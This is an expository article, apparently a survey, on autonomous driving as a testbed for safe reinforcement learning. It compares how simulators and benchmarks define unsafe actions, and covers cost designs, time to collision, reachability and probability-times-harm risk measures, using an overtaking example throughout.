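# Autonomous driving as a testbed for safe reinforcement learning: defining unsafe actions and trading safety against progress

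## Driving as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program called the agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts increasingly chooses actions that lead to higher scores. In driving research the agent controls a car, nearly always a simulated one, because training takes far more driving than anyone could safely do on real roads. For *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two such agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia. One of them completed 630 years of simulated driving in 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor.

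### A car behind a slow lorry

A car comes up behind a slow lorry on a road with one lane in each direction. It can stay behind and arrive later, or pull into the oncoming lane and pass.

Suppose the lorry travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and the car and any oncoming traffic travel at 25 (90 km/h). To get from 20 metres behind the lorry to 20 metres in front of it, the car has to gain about 60 metres, including the lengths of both vehicles. At 10 metres per second faster than the lorry, that takes six seconds. In that time the car and an oncoming car each cover 150 metres, so the driver needs 300 metres of clear road when pulling out, even with no safety margin. Passing saves only a little under a minute over the next two kilometres.

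Researchers have used overtaking on a two-way road as a test for years. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) simulated it with slow vehicles ahead, oncoming vehicles in the other lane, and enough randomness that the agent could not be sure what the others would do. A public version of the task is still available, and the Farama Foundation's documentation, *Two Way*, describes it as a "risk management task". *Learning Based High-Level Decision Making for Abortable Overtaking in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) tested a trained overtaking agent on a real self-driving shuttle. The shuttle aborted both attempts when another car was in the opposite lane, and completed the pass once the lane was empty. Two attempts amount to little more than a demonstration. Overtaking remains a standard test, though often in a less dangerous form. For example,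 *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) uses a four-lane one-way highway, which removes oncoming traffic and the risk of a head-on crash.

### The training loop

A driving simulator divides time into steps, each a tenth of a second long in the Tartu study. At every step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and picks an action. The simulator then moves every vehicle forward by one step and returns a reward and the next observation. The six-second overtake takes sixty steps.

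An agent's observation may be a camera image or a list of numbers. In the Tartu simulator, the list gives the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects and the positions of 200 nearby pieces of road, all within 100 metres. That range is too short to show whether the agent has the 300 metres it needs in the lorry example.

The agent can either set steering and acceleration directly at each step or choose a whole manoeuvre and leave the steering to a conventional controller. Carrara and colleagues used the second approach and gave their agent five choices: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, speed up, slow down, or carry on.

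The reward is a number that the designer attaches to each step. Carrara and colleagues made it proportional to speed and stopped there. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, paid the agent for each metre it advanced along its lane, with a small extra for speed, and added 10 at the end for reaching the destination or subtracted 5 for a crash or for leaving the road. The sum of the rewards over a drive is the return, and the return is what the agent learns to maximise. Most methods shrink rewards that lie further in the future:

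$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. Li and colleagues set it to 0.99. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the penalty for a head-on crash at the end of a six-second overtake has about 55% of its full weight when the car pulls out, and a consequence twenty seconds away has 13%. The discount factor therefore affects how much the agent takes distant dangers into account when choosing an action.

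Training produces a policy, a rule that maps each observation to an action or to a probability for each possible action. In practice, the policy is a neural network that starts out roughly random. In one common family of methods, a second network learns to predict the return from each situation. When an action turns out better than predicted, training makes it more likely in similar situations, and when it turns out worse, less likely. An agent can learn to overtake this way without being told to. At first it pulls out by chance, sometimes into an empty lane and sometimes into an oncoming car, and it learns from the returns when to pull out. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, looked at around 100 studies that used the simulator CARLA and found that more than 80% relied on methods that learn directly from experience,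 without first building a model of how the traffic behaves.

The agent trains in episodes, each a single drive. Delavari and colleagues list the usual endings: the car reaches its goal, collides, strays from its path, breaks a traffic rule, stands still too long or runs out of time. How episodes end affects what the agent learns. If a crash ends the episode, the agent loses the reward it could still have collected, which punishes the crash even if the reward function contains no penalty for it. If a time limit ends the episode, the agent may learn to behave as if nothing came afterwards. Sisask and colleagues, whose episodes last 20 to 40 seconds, addressed this by adding the predicted return of the rest of the drive at the cut-off.

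### The cost, and what makes the learning safe

Many driving tasks return a cost at each step, separate from the reward, to record safety violations. In the safety task that Li and colleagues built, each time step in collision with a vehicle, an obstacle, a pavement or a building adds 1 to the cost. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) uses a cost of 2 for a crash and 2 for leaving the road.

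A cost need not involve a crash. In the overtaking task of Carrara and colleagues, the cost is the share of the episode that the car spends in the oncoming lane. If the lorry example runs for 40 seconds, a six-second overtake has a cost of 0.15, whether the road is empty or an oncoming car has to brake hard to avoid a collision. Similarly, the default reward in the Farama Foundation version gives collisions a weight of zero. Both designs use the oncoming lane as a rough proxy for danger.

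Safe reinforcement learning aims to limit harm as well as maximise reward. It is commonly formulated as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), where the goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays under a set limit. The limit can apply during learning, to the final policy, or to both.

Safety during training and safety of the finished policy can diverge. Li and colleagues compared several ways of training on roads strewn with traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. A version that simply subtracted the cost from the reward learned fastest, but its violations peaked during training. A version that kept adjusting the weight on the cost to hold the total under a limit ended with fewer violations. They also tried learning purely from recorded human driving, which involves no crashes in training because the agent does not drive until it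 has finished learning. The importance of safety during training depends on where the learning happens. Crashes in a simulator hurt nobody, so if a car is trained entirely in simulation, only the finished policy can endanger other road users. If a car goes on learning by trial and error in real traffic, safety during training is the more urgent problem.

### Simulators and benchmarks

More visual detail makes a simulator slower. CARLA, a highly detailed open-source simulator, uses a video-game engine to render towns with weather, traffic and pedestrians, and simulates the camera and laser readings a car would get there. MetaDrive gives up photorealism for speed. It builds unlimited road layouts from standard pieces such as curves, junctions and roundabouts, and can also load recorded real scenes.

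Waymax, a simulator built at Waymo and Google DeepMind, uses no camera images (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023). It runs on the same chips that train the neural networks, and its scenes come from a Waymo collection of more than 100,000 nine-second recordings. PufferDrive goes furthest in prioritizing speed. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports training at 300,000 steps per second on one graphics processor. Each step covers a tenth of a second, so one second of training covers more than eight hours of driving.

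nuPlan is both a large public collection of recorded driving and a simulator for testing planning software on it. *NAVSIM* (2024) presents a benchmark that draws on the same recordings but keeps the real camera images. The policy sees the scene once and commits to a path for the next four seconds, and a simple simulation then plays that path out. This avoids having to invent camera images for places the real car never went. The price is that the policy never has to live with its own mistakes, such as a small drift that leads to a larger one. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes that criticism and introduces a second version, NAVSIM v2, in response.

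### How the other cars behave

A driving simulator has to control every vehicle other than the ego vehicle (the car under study). In log replay, the other vehicles repeat the movements that real vehicles made when the scene was recorded, regardless of what the ego vehicle does. In reactive traffic, they respond to it, usually by following the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a vehicle's acceleration based on its distance to whatever is directly in front and the difference in speed. In self-play, copies of the ego vehicle's policy drive the other cars.

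Neither replayed nor rule-driven traffic behaves like human drivers. Suppose the car pulls out to pass the lorry with 200 metres of clear road when it needs 300. A replayed oncoming car holds its recorded speed and hits the overtaking car, though a real driver would have braked. A rule-driven one brakes, so the bad decision brings no penalty.

Fu and colleagues trained one policy among reactive cars and another among replayed ones, then tested each in both kinds of traffic. The policy trained among reactive cars collided in 6.5% of scenes when the other cars reacted and in about 25% when they did not. Some of the extra collisions are artefacts, since replayed cars hit things that people would avoid. But the policy trained among replayed cars collided in under 9% of scenes in the same replayed traffic. The most likely explanation, which Fu and colleagues also give, is that the first policy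 had learned to rely on other cars stopping for it.

Reactive traffic can also lead to deadlock. On CARLA routes, the Tartu policies sometimes pulled out to pass and met an oncoming car. Both vehicles braked in time to avoid a collision, but then stayed stopped.

### Why researchers choose driving

Driving suits the study of safe reinforcement learning because every metre of progress carries some risk of a crash, while a parked car is safe but useless. This trade-off between safety and progress arises on any trip, at every junction and lane change.

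Serious failures are also rare, which makes them hard to learn from and hard to measure. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites a rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers in the United States. A car driving nonstop at 50 km/h would take almost two years to cover that distance. Competent driving therefore produces very few crashes for a learner to learn from or a tester to count.

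The outcome of a driving decision also depends on other people. For example, whether a late overtake ends in a crash depends partly on how the oncoming driver reacts. Many of reinforcement learning's early successes were in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Drivers compete for the same stretch of road, but they mostly want to avoid hitting each other, so a policy that treats other drivers as opponents or as obstacles models them incorrectly.

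Finally, people already drive, so there is a human standard for comparison, which many other tasks lack. That standard is loose, because the same paper cites a second human figure, one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, that differs from the national figure by a factor of more than thirty. Harder streets probably explain part of the gap. Differences in counting may explain another part, since the national figure covers only crashes reported to the police.

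## What simulators count as a safety violation

The simplest way to define an unsafe action is to list bad events and check at every step whether one is happening. MetaDrive does this with a short cost function, printed in full in its *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*. The function checks, in order, whether the car has left the road, hit another vehicle, or hit an object such as a traffic cone. As soon as it finds one of these events, it sets the cost for that step to 1 and skips the remaining checks. If it finds none, the cost is 0. A car that hits a lorry while sliding off the road therefore incurs a cost of 1 for that step, not 2.

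A crash ends the drive in MetaDrive's ordinary driving task, but in the safety task the car continues after hitting a vehicle or an object, and the cost keeps adding up. The developers say they wanted to study cars in extremely dangerous surroundings, where ending the drive at every crash would make training too hard. Leaving the road still ends the drive, so it adds at most 1 to the cost, while a collision can add much more.

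In one variant of the safety task, researchers train agents on a fixed collection of past drives, with no trial and error. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) supplies the drives, which come from other agents trained in the simulator, some cautious and some reckless. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list collisions, leaving the road and speeding as the violations in these tasks. Speeding differs from the other two because a car can speed for a whole drive without an accident. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses all nine tasks, though its description mentions only collisions and leaving the road.

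### Four benchmarks side by side

CARLA's public leaderboard, now at version 2.1, has a longer list of violations and weights them by severity. *Safety2Drive* (2025) gives the coefficients: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle, 0.60 for a static object, 0.40 for running a red light or failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, and 0.25 for running a stop sign. A single infraction divides the score by one plus its coefficient, so hitting one pedestrian halves the score.

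nuPlan and NAVSIM sort events into two groups. Some multiply the whole score and can halve it or set it to zero, and others only lower an average. *V-Max* (2025), which presents a framework for training driving agents, tabulates nuPlan's version.

| Event | MetaDrive (safety task) | CARLA 2.1 (first infraction) | nuPlan | NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a vehicle | Adds 1 to the cost per step | Cuts the score by 41% | Can set the score to zero, if the car is at fault | Can set the score to zero, if the car is at fault |
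| Hits a pedestrian | Default cost of 1, but no check in the printed function | Cuts the score by 50% | As for a vehicle | As for a vehicle |
| Hits a fixed object | Adds 1 to the cost per step | Cuts the score by 38% | Can halve the score, if the car is at fault | Can halve the score, if the car is at fault |
| Leaves the road | Adds 1 to the cost and ends the drive | Distance driven off the road does not count as progress | Sets the score to zero | Sets the score to zero |
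| Runs a red light | Nothing | Cuts the score by 29% | Nothing | Nothing in version 1; sets the score to zero in version 2 |
| Exceeds the speed limit | Nothing (a violation in the fixed-dataset variant) | Nothing | Lowers the score | Nothing |
| Comes close to a collision | Nothing | Nothing | Lowers the score | Lowers the score |
| Makes too little progress | Nothing until time runs out | Ends the route if the car stays stuck | Can set the score to zero | Lowers the score |

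The red-light row has the widest disagreement. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) noticed it in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* when they tested a single policy, trained by self-play in the Gigaflow simulator, on several benchmarks. They remark that CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan doesn't penalize it at all. Running the light can even raise the nuPlan score, because that score rewards progress and marks down hard braking.

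That remark is reasonably accurate about CARLA. Under the older multipliers that *LangProp* (2024) lists, a vehicle collision reduces the score by 40% and running a red light reduces it by 30%. Under version 2.1, the reductions are 41% and 29%. The word "nearly" is debatable, but CARLA penalizes running a red light at an empty junction roughly seven-tenths as much as a vehicle collision.

nuPlan's silence on red lights has some practical justification. *CaRL* (2025), which trains a driving agent on nuPlan, leaves out penalties for red lights and stop signs partly because the human drivers in the recordings regularly cross the marked zones. Some of those crossings are real and some are labelling errors. With such a penalty, even a perfect copy of the human drive would lose points. *V-Max* takes the other side and adds a red-light check that can set the score to zero. The event itself also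 needs defining, and Sisask and colleagues found that their simulator and CARLA disagreed about when a car has run a light.

The same event can also have different consequences in training and in testing. *CaRL* ends a training drive as soon as the box around the car overlaps another road user or an object, whoever caused the contact, but nuPlan's score counts only collisions that are the car's fault. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead stops a car that crashes, leaves the road or runs a red light, and keeps it there as an obstacle. That car loses the progress it could still have made, and the others get practice steering around it.

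### Counting steps and counting events

Suppose a car scrapes along a parked van for three seconds in a simulator that runs ten steps a second. MetaDrive's safety task checks for contact at every step, so it counts the scrape 30 times. CARLA counts it once, because it applies its coefficient once per infraction.

A per-step cost gives the car a reason to break off contact quickly, while a per-event cost adds no further penalty after the first touch. But the per-event count is closer to how police and insurers count crashes, and it does not depend on the simulator's step rate. Running the simulator at twenty steps a second would double the per-step cost of the scrape to 60, with no change in the driving. A per-event count does need a rule for when one event ends and the next begins, since a car bouncing along a barrier could be counted as having one collision or several.

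Per-step counting can also rank crashes in the wrong order. A head-on collision that throws the two cars apart within two steps has a cost of 2, while the scrape has a cost of 30. An agent that minimised this cost would prefer the head-on collision. It is unclear how often such cases occur in practice, but the cost function does not rule them out.

The number of crash steps in a drive is easy to confuse with the number of cars the ego vehicle hit. The two are equal only if every contact lasts a single step, yet MetaDrive's developers suggest summing the crash steps to find out how many cars were hit. In the ordinary task the counts are the same, because the first crash ends the drive.

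The choice also affects what a cost limit means. Li and colleagues set the limit for a whole drive at 1, which a single step of contact uses up. The fixed-dataset tasks have limits of 10, 20 and 40, for drives of up to 1,000 steps. If every violating step adds 1 and there are ten steps a second, an agent can average one, two or four seconds of violation per drive and still meet the limit. Koirala and colleagues call such an agent safe, following the benchmark's convention. The total cost does not show whether those seconds were mild speeding or contact with another car.

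Violations can also be measured by distance or duration. *TransFuser* (2022), which tests a driving agent in CARLA, reports off-road driving in kilometres and other infractions as a number of events. *V-Max* grades the time a car spends straddling two lanes, giving full marks up to 3.4 seconds, half marks up to 5.7 seconds, and none beyond that. Its developers based those thresholds on the behaviour of expert drivers. Graded thresholds suit behaviour such as lane straddling, which is harmless when brief, but make less sense for collisions, which do most of their harm in the first tenth of a second.

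### A cone and a pedestrian

MetaDrive sets the default cost of hitting a person at 1, the same as for hitting a cone. The printed cost function never applies this value, because it checks for collisions with vehicles and objects but not with people. Unless the simulator also registers the person as an object, hitting someone adds nothing to the cost, so the cost gives an agent trained on the default no reason to avoid pedestrians. This is probably an oversight, and a user can fix it in a couple of lines.

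A flat cost has practical effects even without pedestrians. ALF's developers noticed that MetaDrive's reward function subtracts the same amount for every kind of crash, so they gave their reinforcement learning library an optional extra penalty for hitting vehicles. By default, it adds 20 to MetaDrive's penalty of 5, so hitting a car is penalized five times as heavily as running off the road. There is no particular reason to use 20, but any set of penalties involves choosing a ratio, even if the penalties are equal.

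CARLA does penalize hitting a pedestrian more than hitting a static object, but its coefficient for a pedestrian is less than twice as large. Hitting a person takes 50% off the score, and hitting a lamp post takes 38% off. This ratio is easier to defend as a way to keep scores readable, since a realistic ratio would make the effect of every other infraction too small to notice. Few people would accept CARLA's ratio as a measure of how much worse it is to hit a person.

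Neither scheme accounts for impact speed. A bump at walking pace and a crash at 90 km/h have the same cost in MetaDrive and the same coefficient in CARLA. This weakens the incentive to brake once a collision is unavoidable, even though braking can still save a life.

### The overtake that succeeds

Suppose again that the car passes the lorry with 200 metres of clear road instead of 300, and that the oncoming driver brakes in time. No event on MetaDrive's list has occurred, so the cost is 0, as it would be if the car had waited behind the lorry. The reward is higher than for waiting, because the car has covered more ground. Training will therefore make the overtake more likely.

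If the oncoming driver does not brake, the two cars collide after four seconds. The cost function returns 0 for about forty steps and then 1. The car made the bad decision at the start, but the cost is attached to its action at the time of the collision, when it may well be braking as hard as it can, which is the right thing to do by then.

A defender of event-based costs can reasonably answer both problems by pointing out that reinforcement learning averages over many drives. If such an overtake ends in a crash one time in twenty, its expected cost is at least 0.05 per attempt, and an agent that tries it often enough will learn this. The developers of highway-env, the collection of driving tasks that includes the two-way overtaking task, take this view in its documentation. They prefer not to reward keeping a safe distance directly, and want the agent to discover that keeping one is worthwhile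 because the car in front could brake at any time.

There is some evidence from large-scale training that penalising collisions at the moment of contact can teach a system to recognise the situations that lead to them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used such a penalty, then examined the network that had learned to predict future return. It gave low values to cars taking a corner too fast or closing quickly on another vehicle, before any contact. But this took 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, and the reward also included terms for lane-keeping, traffic signals and smoothness, so the collision penalty may not fully explain the result.

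Event-based costs also take almost no extra computation, because a simulator already has to detect contact to move the vehicles realistically. This matters when a training run has a trillion steps. These costs require no model of what other drivers will do and no threshold for a safe distance. Two laboratories that replay the same simulated drive will get the same violation count. People who disagree about how a car should drive also mostly agree that it should avoid collisions.

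That agreement covers only whether contact occurred, not whether the policy's driving caused it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that about 42% of their policy's 187 collisions in Waymax were in scenes that began with the car already touching something, usually a pedestrian. In nuPlan, they traced nine of 15 collisions to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user appearing inside the car. They had a reason to be generous because they were judging their own policy, but no driver could avoid a collision that exists at the first step, so even a perfect driver would have some collisions on these benchmarks.

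Tests also include too few drives for their averages to reliably reflect rare crashes. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* averages each published figure over 180 test drives, 20 for each combination of three cost limits and three training runs. Suppose an agent makes one reckless overtake per drive, and one in 200 of these overtakes ends in a crash. The chance that all 180 drives pass without a crash is $0.995^{180}$, or about 41%. In that case, the agent would have the same collision cost as one that never overtook. If only one in 2,000 overtakes ends in a crash, the chance of seeing no crashes rises to 91%.

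## Judging danger before a crash happens

If the car pulls out to pass the lorry with only 200 metres of clear road, it will collide with the oncoming vehicle four seconds later unless it drops back. For about two seconds after pulling out, it can still slow down and return to its place behind the lorry, but after that it can't avoid the crash. These times assume that the oncoming driver never brakes, the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and steering takes no time.

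The unsafe event here is the contact at four seconds. An unsafe state is one from which a crash is unavoidable, or at least likely, and the car enters one at two seconds, with 100 metres of empty road still ahead. An unsafe action is one that leads into such a state, so which action counts as unsafe depends on how strictly we define the state. If only an unavoidable crash counts, the unsafe action is failing to brake by two seconds, because until then the car can still avoid the crash. If a likely crash is enough, pulling out is already unsafe for a policy that rarely aborts an overtake, but may be acceptable for one that always aborts in time.

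Ideally, a training signal would use the probability that each situation leads to a crash. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* that crashes are too rare for anyone to label recorded driving with that probability. Researchers therefore use substitutes that they can calculate.

### Time to collision

The oldest common substitute is time to collision (TTC), which Li, Zhong and colleagues trace to work by Hayward in 1972. It is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion:

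$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

A car 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision (TTC) of 2 seconds. TTC is infinite when the gap is not closing, so two cars both travelling at 25 metres per second have an infinite TTC even if they are only 3 metres apart. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the gap disappears in under 0.9 seconds, before most drivers in the car behind would have touched the brake.

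A change of direction can raise the time to collision (TTC) without removing the danger. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes a simulated car following a cyclist on a two-way road with congested oncoming traffic. The baseline agent started with a TTC of 3.2 seconds and steered slightly aside, which made the TTC infinite. It then tried to overtake, leaving the cyclist very little room.

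A TTC also needs a threshold before it can be used to judge safety. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of simulated driving scenarios, uses 0.5 seconds for "unsafe" and 1.0 second for a near miss. In the failed overtake, the TTC to the oncoming car is 2 seconds when the crash becomes unavoidable, so the near-miss threshold is reached one second too late. But a car moving towards a wall at 1 metre per second from 80 centimetres away is also under that threshold, even though it can stop within about 6 centimetres.

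Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, address this by calculating a required time for each situation. This is the reaction time, plus the closing speed divided by the available braking, plus an allowance for uncertainty. With a reaction time of 1 second, braking of 8 metres per second squared and no allowance, the car closing at 5 metres per second needs 1.6 seconds and has 2 seconds available. The overtaking car needs 7.25 seconds and has 4 when it pulls out, so the test flags the overtake from the start. A neural network then adjusts the required time by up to a factor of two to suit the context. The full method can score a drive only after it has finished, because it uses the paths that everyone took.

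TTC is easy to turn into a training signal. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026) uses it to penalise risky interactions between cars crossing a junction, and sets a minimum closing speed in the formula to avoid dividing by zero. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) combines a TTC term with a fixed penalty of 50 for any collision. The main benefit is earlier and more frequent feedback. If every step with a TTC below 3 seconds were penalised, the failed overtake would produce about thirty penalties before the crash, whereas an event-based cost would produce none.

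An agent can escape the penalty by matching the speed of the car in front, however close it is. Delavari and colleagues list another reward term, time headway, that covers this case. It is the gap divided by the following car's speed. At 25 metres per second with a gap of 3 metres, the headway is 0.12 seconds, which is below any sensible threshold.

### Steps to the next violation

The TTC formula assumes that everyone keeps their present motion. An alternative is to learn from experience how soon trouble usually follows. Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested an existing method of this kind, called Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning.

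After each training drive, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. It labels every step that has a violation 0, and every other step with the number of steps until the next violation, up to a cap of 60. It then groups the labels in pairs, which gives 30 classes. The last class also covers steps with no violation ahead. A small network learns to predict the probability of each class from the car's observation $s$:

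$$S_t(s) = P(\delta(s) = t \mid s)$$

Here $\delta(s)$ is the number of steps until the next violation. The policy receives these probabilities as extra input. The cost function still counts only crashes and leaving the road, so the method gives the agent an early warning without penalising it for being in danger.

If an overtake ends in a crash four seconds after the car pulls out, the algorithm assigns the moment of pulling out to class 40. If one in twenty such overtakes ends this way, a well-trained network would give class 40 a probability of about 5%. Without the network, the agent would have to infer this risk from its returns.

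These labels depend on the policy that was driving and the traffic around it. The algorithm keeps examples from all of training, so poor early driving could make a situation look more dangerous than it is for the improved policy. More worryingly, the network could underestimate danger by learning from this study's reactive traffic that late overtakes are safe. The labels also ignore severity, so being ten steps from leaving the road gets the same label as being ten steps from hitting a pedestrian.

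Keswani and Bhattacharyya added the predictions to five safe reinforcement learning algorithms. They trained each on 5,000 recorded scenes from Waymo, and separately on 5,000 from nuPlan's Boston data, then tested on 1,000 new scenes from each source. On the Waymo scenes, the predictions lowered the average cost for four of the five algorithms and raised the share of completed drives for four. On nuPlan, the cost fell for three and more than doubled for the other two. Only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets. The significance tests compared scenes, not the four training runs per algorithm, so new runs could well produce a different pattern.

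The results with noisy sensors are more encouraging. When the researchers added random noise to the distance readings, the average cost of one algorithm, CPO, rose from about 2 to more than 10 at fairly low noise levels, but it stayed below 3 when CPO used the predictions. The version with predictions was also more cautious, and it completed 82% of drives on the clean Waymo scenes, compared with 88% without them.

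### States with no way out

The predicted number of steps to a violation depends on how the current policy drives, whereas reachability analysis tests whether any way of driving would avoid the crash. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this analysis with separate functions for the event, the state and the action.

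The event function $h(x)$ is positive when the car overlaps an obstacle or passes the limit of stable handling, beyond which it may skid. The action function $Q(x,u)$ is the worst value of $h$ that will occur over the coming seconds if the car takes action $u$ now and then responds as well as it can, while disturbances such as bumps in the road are as unhelpful as possible. The state function $V(x)$ is the value of $Q$ for the best available action:

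$$Q(x,u) = \max_{d} \max\left[h(x),\ \min_{u'} Q(x',u')\right], \qquad V(x) = \min_{u} Q(x,u)$$

Here $d$ is the disturbance and $x'$ is the next state. If $V(x)$ is positive, every control input can end in a violation. If $Q(x,u)$ is positive but $V(x)$ is not, the action $u$ is unsafe, but a better one is still available.

A car that can only brake in a straight line cannot avoid a stationary obstacle that is closer than its stopping distance, $v^2/2a$. On a slippery surface that allows 2.9 metres per second squared of braking, this distance is about 38 metres at 15 metres per second and 17 metres at 10. The corresponding times to collision (TTCs) are about 2.5 and 1.7 seconds, so no single TTC threshold marks the point where a crash becomes unavoidable at both speeds.

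A car that can also steer and skid has too many possible states to calculate $V$ exactly, so Jiang and colleagues estimated it from data. Five professional drivers performed more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres in a real car, and the researchers expanded the recordings to about 4.4 million samples. They converted the estimate into a cost that is zero while $V$ is zero or below and rises to 1 as $V$ increases. Reachability only guides training here, though engineers also use it to block actions.

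In simulation, agents had to steer round one stationary obstacle on a slippery road and return to the lane. Over ten random seeds, agents trained with this cost never hit the obstacle and always reached the target. Agents trained with a cost based on $h$, which depends only on the present moment, never hit it either, but only 70% reached the target without leaving the road or turning too far. The benefit was therefore in recovering from the manoeuvre, which an event-based comparison that counted only collisions would not have shown.

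The researchers also tried the policy in a real car at about 15 metres per second and compared it with a conventional planner and controller. The peak turning rate was 15.5 degrees per second with the policy and 32.1 with the conventional system, which suggests a much calmer manoeuvre. This appears to be a single comparison, and neither test included moving traffic.

In traffic, the definition can be too lenient. For the first two seconds of the failed overtake, a perfect driver could still drop back, so $V$ is not positive and pulling out carries no penalty. A slower or less skilled agent gets no warning until it is too late. The definition can also be too strict, depending on which disturbances it allows. If oncoming drivers may swerve across the line at any moment, almost every state on a two-way road is unsafe, and no action is absolutely safe.

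An earlier measure avoids the sharp boundary by counting how many options remain. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, defined danger as the share of safe routes that other road users take away. If $Z_0$ is the set of safe routes on an empty road and $Z$ the set with traffic present, then

$$\text{danger} = \frac{|Z_0| - |Z|}{|Z_0|}$$

They rewarded a second controller for keeping this number low and let it override an existing driving agent. In 1,000 simulated scenes where another car cuts in, crashes fell from 565 to 128. The controller had trained on one version of the scene, so it generalised, though only to variations of the same hazard. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the measure gives every safe route equal weight. Waiting behind the lorry for a line of oncoming cars to pass could therefore score as dangerous because few routes are open,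 even though waiting is the right choice.

### Probability times harm

None of these measures separates a scraped bumper from a death. Li and Okhrin do this by defining risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, $R = P \times H$. Their formula for harm is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_a}}$$

Here $c_0$ is 4.457, $c_1$ is 0.177, and $c_a$ depends on the angle of impact. The effective collision speed $\Delta v$ depends on mass and is higher for the lighter party. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist from the side at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The formula gives a harm of 0.07 for the cyclist and 0.02 for the people in the car. At 20 metres per second, the cyclist's harm rises to 0.29, while the harm to the people in the car barely changes.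 Unlike MetaDrive's flat cost, the harm value falls if the car brakes before an unavoidable collision.

The probability of a crash is harder to calculate. Li and Okhrin predict where each road user will be and check whether the car's planned position overlaps the predicted one. If it does, they calculate the probability from the distance between the two positions and the uncertainty of the prediction; otherwise they set it to zero. Their method therefore assigns no risk to a plan that misses a cyclist's predicted position by ten centimetres, although cyclists wobble by more than that.

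The designer must also choose whose risk to count. In what Li and Okhrin call the selfish version, the cost includes only the risk to the ego vehicle. The ethical version adds three terms with equal weights: the average risk over all road users, the average difference in risk between them, and the largest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely.

The second term can reward making someone worse off, which is a standard objection to equality as a goal in itself. If a car's risk is 0.02 and a cyclist's is 0.08, the average is 0.05 and the difference is 0.06, so the first two terms add up to 0.11. If the car's risk rises to 0.06, the average becomes 0.07 and the difference 0.02, so the sum falls to 0.09 even though nobody is safer.

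Treating everyone's risk alike is itself a moral position. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) starts instead from the idea that different road users have different moral claims on the car. Li and Okhrin note that adding weights to their method could give pedestrians and cyclists priority, but they did not add any.

Li and Okhrin trained their agents on 1,300 scenes recorded by Waymo and tested them on 75 others. With the strictest cost limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 for the ethical version, 0.099 for the selfish one and 0.398 for an agent trained without a risk cost. Most of the reduction came from having any risk cost, probably because a car that avoids being hit also avoids hitting others. The gap between the ethical and selfish versions is small compared with the variation between scenes, but it is in the same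 direction as the simulation results in *autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, where a selfish algorithm exposed cyclists to higher risk than an ethical one. That article, from the Munich ethics institute IEAI, describes the planning software from which Li and Okhrin took their risk formula. The revised version of their paper, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, reports 25–45% fewer conflicts at matched rates of task success.

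Multiplying probability by harm also does not distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. A 1% chance of a harm of 0.5 and a 50% chance of a harm of 0.01 both give a risk of 0.005. One alternative is to average only the worst outcomes. Over the worst 5%, the average harm is 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, apply the same idea to returns by training their agent to maximise the average of its worst ones. Li and Okhrin's largest-harm term ignores probability altogether, so a very unlikely crash can dominate it.

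### When the measure becomes the target

Predictive measures can produce little feedback. Li and Okhrin found that their risk cost was close to zero at most steps, with occasional spikes. The agent kept its cost under the limit only when training returned more often to the moments that the agent had predicted badly.

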